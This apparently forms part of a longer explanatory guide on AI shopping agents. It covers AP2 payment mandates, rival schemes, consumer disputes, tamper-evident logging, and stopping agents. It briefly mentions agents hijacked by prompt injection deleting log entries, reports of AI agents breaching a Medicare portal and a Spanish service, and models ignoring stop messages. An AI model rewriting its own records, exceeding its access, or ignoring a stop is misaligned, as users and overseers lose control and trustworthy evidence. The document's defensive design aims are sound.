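A mandate is a signed record of what the user authorised an agent to buy or do, and within what limits. Google introduced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to carry mandates between the companies involved in a purchase. AP2's current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, describes two kinds. The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the shop. The payment mandate covers the money and goes to the card network, the company that processes the shop's payments and the wallet that holds the user's card.

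If the user wants to leave while the agent shops, she signs open mandates, which contain limits instead of a finished order. For the water filter, they might look like this:

```json
[
  {
    "vct": "mandate.checkout.open.1",
    "constraints": [
      { "type": "checkout.line_items",
        "items": [{
          "id": "filter",
          "acceptable_items": [
            { "id": "2207", "title": "Replacement water filter" }
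          ],
          "quantity": 1 }] },
      { "type": "checkout.allowed_merchants",
        "allowed": [{ "id": "shop-1", "name": "Example Shop" }] }
    ],
    "cnf": { "jwk": { "kty": "EC", "crv": "P-256",
                      "x": "QpSy...", "y": "37HL..." } },
    "exp": 1796034900
  },
  {
    "vct": "mandate.payment.open.1",
    "constraints": [
      { "type": "payment.amount_range",
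        "currency": "EUR", "max": 4000 },
      { "type": "payment.allowed_payees",
        "allowed": [{ "id": "shop-1", "name": "Example Shop" }] },
      { "type": "payment.reference",
        "conditional_transaction_id": "FzLo..." }
    ],
    "cnf": { "jwk": { "kty": "EC", "crv": "P-256",
                      "x": "QpSy...", "y": "37HL..." } },
    "exp": 1796034900
  }
]
```

The maximum of 4000 is in cents. The last constraint ties the payment to the checkout mandate, so that a thief can't use it to pay for a different order. The purchase then works as follows:

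1. The agent drafts the mandates from the user's instruction.
2. A trusted surface, such as a wallet app, shows her the contents. No language model may control this screen. She approves with a fingerprint or something similar, and the trusted surface signs the mandates.
3. The agent fills a basket, and the shop returns a signed checkout that lists the goods and terms.
4. The agent's software writes closed mandates for this particular checkout and signs them with the agent's own key.
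5. The wallet checks the payment mandates against the user's limits and releases a payment token.
6. The shop checks the basket against the checkout mandates and passes the token to its payment processor.
7. The processor checks that the payment belongs to this checkout and takes the money. The shop and the processor each return a signed receipt.

If the user is present, the agent fills the basket and she then approves the finished order. According to the specification, an ordinary checkout can often serve the same purpose in that case.

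AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every language model in the chain as a possible attacker and requires ordinary code to make all the checks. This mandate lists only filter 2207, so unlike the shop's token, it would block an order for a coffee mug. However, the user has to approve the product, or a list of acceptable products, in advance. Splitting the mandates also improves on a price limit in the shop's own ordering function, because the shop shouldn't learn that she would have paid €40 unless it processes its own payments.

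The mandate doesn't rule out the subscription, however. AP2 rejects a basket with an extra item, but none of its standard constraints covers repeat deliveries. If the shop lists one filter for €38 and records the three-month schedule elsewhere in the checkout, the order could pass every check. By default, the payment mandate allows only one payment, so the shop couldn't use it to charge for the second delivery but could try the card stored in her account.

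Developers can add constraints to AP2, and one for "no repeat deliveries" would be easy to define. A shop that didn't recognise it would have to treat the check as failed, and could then ask the user to approve the order herself. This is a sensible default, but new constraints will interrupt users until most shops support them.

The protocol has other small problems. Its documentation defines the maximum amount in whole cents but gives 100.50 in one of its examples. If a developer wrote 40.00 for the filter in the same style, a wallet that followed the definition would read it as 40 cents. AP2 also relies mainly on the agent's software not to use one open mandate for two orders. Wallets and processors may reject the second order but don't have to.

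### What the other schemes prove

The competing schemes differ in what they let the shop or the bank verify.

| Scheme | What it can prove | To whom | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | The user approved this order, or limits that it satisfies | The shop, and separately the wallet, card network and payment processor | Version 0.2, with an industry group developing it further |
| OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol | A payment token is valid for this seller, up to a set amount | The seller and its payment processor | Published in September 2025 |
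| Visa and Mastercard's agentic tokens | An agent may use this card within recorded limits | The card network and the bank that issued the card | In early use, including through Link |
| American Express's Intent Intelligence | The customer approved recorded instructions before the purchase | American Express | Published in October 2026, with no live integrations |
| x402 | Someone has authorised payment of the price a server asked for | That server | In use, under a new foundation |

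Agentic Payment Research's *Protocol Deep Dive* describes the OpenAI–Stripe protocol as a direct connection between an assistant and a shop's checkout. Its payment token limits what a seller can charge, but it doesn't serve as the user's signature on the terms of the order. The token would probably be enough to buy the filter, but less useful in a dispute about the ticked box.

American Express records the customer's instructions earlier than the others do. The Paypers' *American Express publishes Intent Intelligence framework* explains that the customer approves the merchant, budget and other preferences, which the company receives before the agent buys anything. The company can then compare the purchase with these instructions in time to decline it.

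x402 is designed for a different kind of purchase. A server answers a request with a price, and the agent's software repeats the request with a payment attached. This suits small purchases by software, such as a single article or database query, where there may be nothing to deliver or return. The server learns that it will get its money, not whether a person wanted the article. Biometric Update's *Delegated identity stack emerges for AI agents to authenticate, act and pay* reports that the x402 Foundation has 40 members, including Visa, Mastercard, Google and Stripe.

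Many companies support several schemes, which makes a single winner unlikely. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) advises merchants not to wait for one. The FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry group behind passkeys, announced in April that it would develop standards from AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent. Kaushik, its chief technology officer, says the two are complementary because AP2 defines what the user consents to and Verifiable Intent provides evidence of that consent, which banks and merchants can check.

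Neither a signature nor a token tracks spending over several months. EMVCo, which maintains the technical specifications for card payments, has proposed shared "Intent Services" where companies could look up and update what a user has authorised, including recurring purchases and running budgets. With a shared record, companies might catch the second filter delivery as it happens. But the proposal is a draft framework whose comment period ended on 30 September, so shops don't yet have a finished specification to build on.

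### A dispute over the ticked box

Suppose the agent overlooked the subscription box. Three months later, a second filter arrives and the shop charges another €38. The user says she asked for a one-time purchase, and the shop says she subscribed.

| Party | What it can show without a mandate | What open mandates add |
|---|---|---|
| Shop | Her account placed an order with the box ticked | The agent, not the user, signed the final order |
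| Card issuer | The shop charged her card twice | She approved one payment of at most €40 |
| User | Her instruction, if she or the operator kept it | She approved one filter, though not that she refused a subscription |

If there is no mandate, the shop has better evidence than she does. The agent worked in her session, so the shop's log looks as if she had left the box ticked herself. The record of her conversation with the agent supports her account, but the shop cannot verify that this record is complete and unaltered.

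Open mandates help her most with the second charge, because she approved only one payment. They help less with the subscription itself. If she approved the finished order in person, the mandate could even hurt her, because her signature would cover the shop's terms, including a delivery schedule she may not have noticed.

*AP2 Mandates*, part of the related shopping protocol UCP, states that the checkout mandate protects the business and the payment mandate protects the funds. These two records go to different companies, so someone has to bring them together to resolve a dispute. AP2 explains how to check that they match but doesn't specify how long each company must keep them or how the user can obtain them.

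**United States.** If the shop were American, the user probably couldn't escape the contract just because software made it. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every state except New York has adopted, "electronic agents" can form contracts even if no person reviews what they do. The federal E-SIGN Act also protects these contracts if the software's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

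The uniform act lets an individual undo certain errors, but it was written for a person who makes a mistake while dealing with somebody else's automated system. The system must have given her no chance to prevent or correct the error, and she must report it promptly, return what she received and not have benefited from it. Here, her own agent made the mistake, so a court might apply the ordinary law of mistake instead. She may have a better argument under the federal law on online subscriptions. It requires clear terms and the customer's express informed consent, and a pre-ticked box is poor evidence of consent.

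Her grounds for disputing her agent's purchase with the bank depend on whether she paid by credit or debit card, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). With a credit card, she can dispute a charge for goods she did not accept, so she should refuse the second filter and complain promptly. Regulation E, which covers debit cards, generally does not treat a payment as unauthorised if the customer gave her card to the person who made it. She can, however, stop future recurring payments by giving her bank at least three business days' notice.

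Mint reports that some banks plan to treat an agent like a relative or friend the customer lent her card to. This is bad for the customer, because it makes the agent's mistake look like a purchase she allowed. Arguing that an agent is only a tool helped Perplexity in court, but it wouldn't obviously help her, since it would mean she made the purchase herself.

**European Union.** The user's position is much better here. Under the Consumer Rights Directive, a shop needs a consumer's express consent to any payment beyond the main purchase. If it infers consent from a default option that she had to reject, she is entitled to a refund of that payment. This rule seems to cover the extra filters, although the shop could argue that the subscription was itself the main purchase. If the shop ticked the box in advance, it would have a weak argument for blaming the agent for leaving it ticked.

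She can usually also withdraw from an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason, and since June 2026 online shops have had to provide a function for doing so. But for regular deliveries the 14 days start with the first delivery, so they would normally be over before the second filter arrived. The right also doesn't cover some sealed goods once the customer has opened them, for health or hygiene reasons, and this might apply to a filter.

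EU law also requires an order button with a label that makes clear the customer must pay, and the customer isn't bound by the order if the shop omits that label. It isn't obvious how this rule applies to a declared action, where the agent calls a function and nobody sees a button. A shop could avoid the question by sending the user to an ordinary final page.

**The agent's operator.** None of these rules automatically makes the operator pay for its agent's mistake. A New York enforcement attorney on the panel that PYMNTS covered thought AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. This seems reasonable because the operator is best able to fix an agent that overlooks boxes, but it would be unfair if the shop designed the page to mislead.

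American Express plans to cover some mistakes made by AI shopping agents. According to ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026), the agent would have to be registered and have sent the customer's approved instructions, and the customer would have to try returning the item first. The company may reject claims based on subjective requests such as "best" or "really nice". A claim over a one-time order of a numbered filter for at most €40 would be among the easier ones to prove, provided the instructions included "one-time".

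Mondaq's *Who Said 'Buy'?* gives a harder example, in which a shopper asks an agent for the best deal on running shoes and gets a pair she would never have chosen. The agent stayed within her budget, so the dispute is over whether it followed her instructions. Her signature can't settle that, because the instruction she signed was vague.

Shops could at least state more clearly what happens in a dispute. Biometric Update's *‘Age of agentics’ prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability* describes the Legal Context Protocol, which the American Arbitration Association launched with several partners. The protocol lets agents find and verify a transaction's terms, its governing law and how to resolve a dispute. But an agent may still accept a shop's arbitration clause without the user understanding what she has given up.

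### Keeping a record that the agent can't rewrite

A mandate records what the user authorised, and a log has to cover the rest of the task. It should identify the user and the agent, state the agent's authority, and record what the software showed the user and what the agent then did. For the disputed order, a useful entry might read:

```
User        Customer 4821
Agent       shopping-agent.example, version 3.2, task 7731
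Authority   One filter, one payment, at most €40, until 10:35
Shown       10:18  1 filter, €38.00, repeats: no
Approved    10:18  Passkey on the user's phone
Sent        10:19  1 filter, €38.00, repeats: every 3 months
Result      10:19  Shop accepted order 55120
```

The fourth and sixth lines differ, so the error arose between the confirmation screen and the order. If both read "every 3 months", that would mean the software had shown her the subscription and she had approved it. A log that recorded only "order placed, €38" would look the same in both cases. The agent's explanation of its choices may help a developer find the fault, but it isn't reliable evidence of what happened, so the log should record it separately from the actions.

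The agent must not be able to alter this record. A hijacked agent could delete the line that shows five filters, and even one that hasn't been hijacked might change an entry it mistakes for an error while tidying up its files. The browser, the operating system or the service should therefore write the record from the data it actually sent or received.

A hash chain makes later changes visible. If eₙ is the newest entry and H is a function that computes a short fingerprint of any text, the software calculates

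hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ + eₙ)

where the plus sign joins the previous fingerprint to the new entry. Changing an old entry changes its fingerprint and every later one. Someone who controls the whole log could still recalculate the chain from the beginning, so the software should regularly send the latest fingerprint to another party, such as the user's phone. Even then, the chain can't reveal an action that nobody recorded in the first place.

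Detailed logs are also a privacy risk. Over a year, a shopping agent's log could show someone's address, medicines, debts and gifts, and screenshots might include messages from other people. AP2 limits this risk for purchases by keeping the list of goods out of the payment mandate, so the bank gets the amount without necessarily learning what the person bought. The agent's operator may still see both the amount and the goods.

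The operator can keep the personal details outside the chain and store only their fingerprints in it, so that deleting the details doesn't break the chain. As with hashed user IDs, each fingerprint needs a secret value so that outsiders can't guess the contents. The operator shouldn't delete everything after the 14-day withdrawal period, because the user in this example only discovered the subscription after three months. A reasonable compromise would be to delete screenshots within days and keep the signed order until the period for disputing it ends.

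### Tracing an agent after a breach

Two incidents in 2026, neither of them an ordinary consumer errand, show why the service needs its own record. In June, an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government received a report of the incident in September. After three months, routine deletion may have removed the log entries a service needs to work out which files an agent opened. If the agent didn't identify itself, the remaining entries might also look like those of any other visitor.

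Spain's data-protection agency received its first notification of a breach allegedly carried out by an AI agent. According to Biometric Update's *Agents are going rogue*, the agent searched for weaknesses until it could log in, then found others that let it change personal data and see invoices. The article calls the agent rogue, but the agency's announcement, as quoted there, doesn't establish whether the agent departed from its instructions or somebody told it to break in.

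The service's log can show which account changed a customer's details and when. Investigators would usually also need the operator's records to find out who started the agent and what they asked it to do. An attacker who runs a model on his own computer has no reason to keep those records, so logs are most useful for tracing mistakes by cooperative operators and are much weaker evidence against someone who planned a breach.

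### Stopping the agent and reversing its work

An action is easiest to undo before it takes effect. An agent can prepare an email or a bank transfer as a draft, just as a basket is a draft of an order. The service can also delay an action after accepting it. For example, the shop could hold the filter order for 30 minutes and let the user cancel with one click. Card payments already allow this, because a shop can reserve €38 when it takes the order and collect the money only when it sends the parcel.

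The delay helps only if the user learns about the order in time. A message that reads only "order confirmed" wouldn't alert her to the subscription, so it should repeat the delivery schedule and include a link to cancel. A delay also doesn't suit every purchase. A shop can hold a filter for half an hour without much trouble, but an agent trying to buy one of the last concert tickets needs the sale to be final immediately.

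The user may also want to stop the agent partway through the task. What she can achieve depends on how far it has got:

| Moment when she stops it | What stopping achieves | What remains to be done |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is comparing filters | It prevents the purchase | Nothing |
| The filter is in the basket | It prevents the order | Empty the basket |
| The shop is processing the order | Perhaps nothing | Check whether the order went through |
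| The shop has accepted the order | It prevents further orders | Cancel the order and any subscription |
| The filter has arrived | It prevents further orders | Return the filter and cancel any subscription |

A stop button must take away the agent's ability to act, because the model may not follow a message telling it to stop. The operator's software should disable the agent's key, cancel its access tokens and close its session with the shop. The shop may still accept a cancelled token until it expires, so the wallet should also refuse to release any more money. AP2 recommends short expiry times and a way for users to manage active mandates, but leaves much of the design to the agent's developer. The user would need a list of all her active mandates, including old ones she may have forgotten.

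In the third row of the table, the connection breaks after the agent sends the order, so neither she nor the agent knows whether the shop received it. Ordering again could result in a second filter. The agent should give every order a unique number, so that its software can check with the shop whether that order arrived and the shop can recognise a repeated request.

If a user stops an agent partway through a longer task, she can be worse off than if it had finished or never started. For example, if she stops it after it has cancelled her old internet contract but before it has arranged a new one, she has no connection. The agent should do the reversible steps first and leave any step it can't undo until everything else is ready. Here, it would secure the new contract before ending the old one.

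Some actions can't be fully undone. The user can ask a shop to delete her address from a public review, but she can't make people who saw it forget it. Money sent in a cryptocurrency normally comes back only if the recipient returns it, and an instant bank transfer can be nearly as hard to recover. A refund doesn't restore the time she spent returning a filter.
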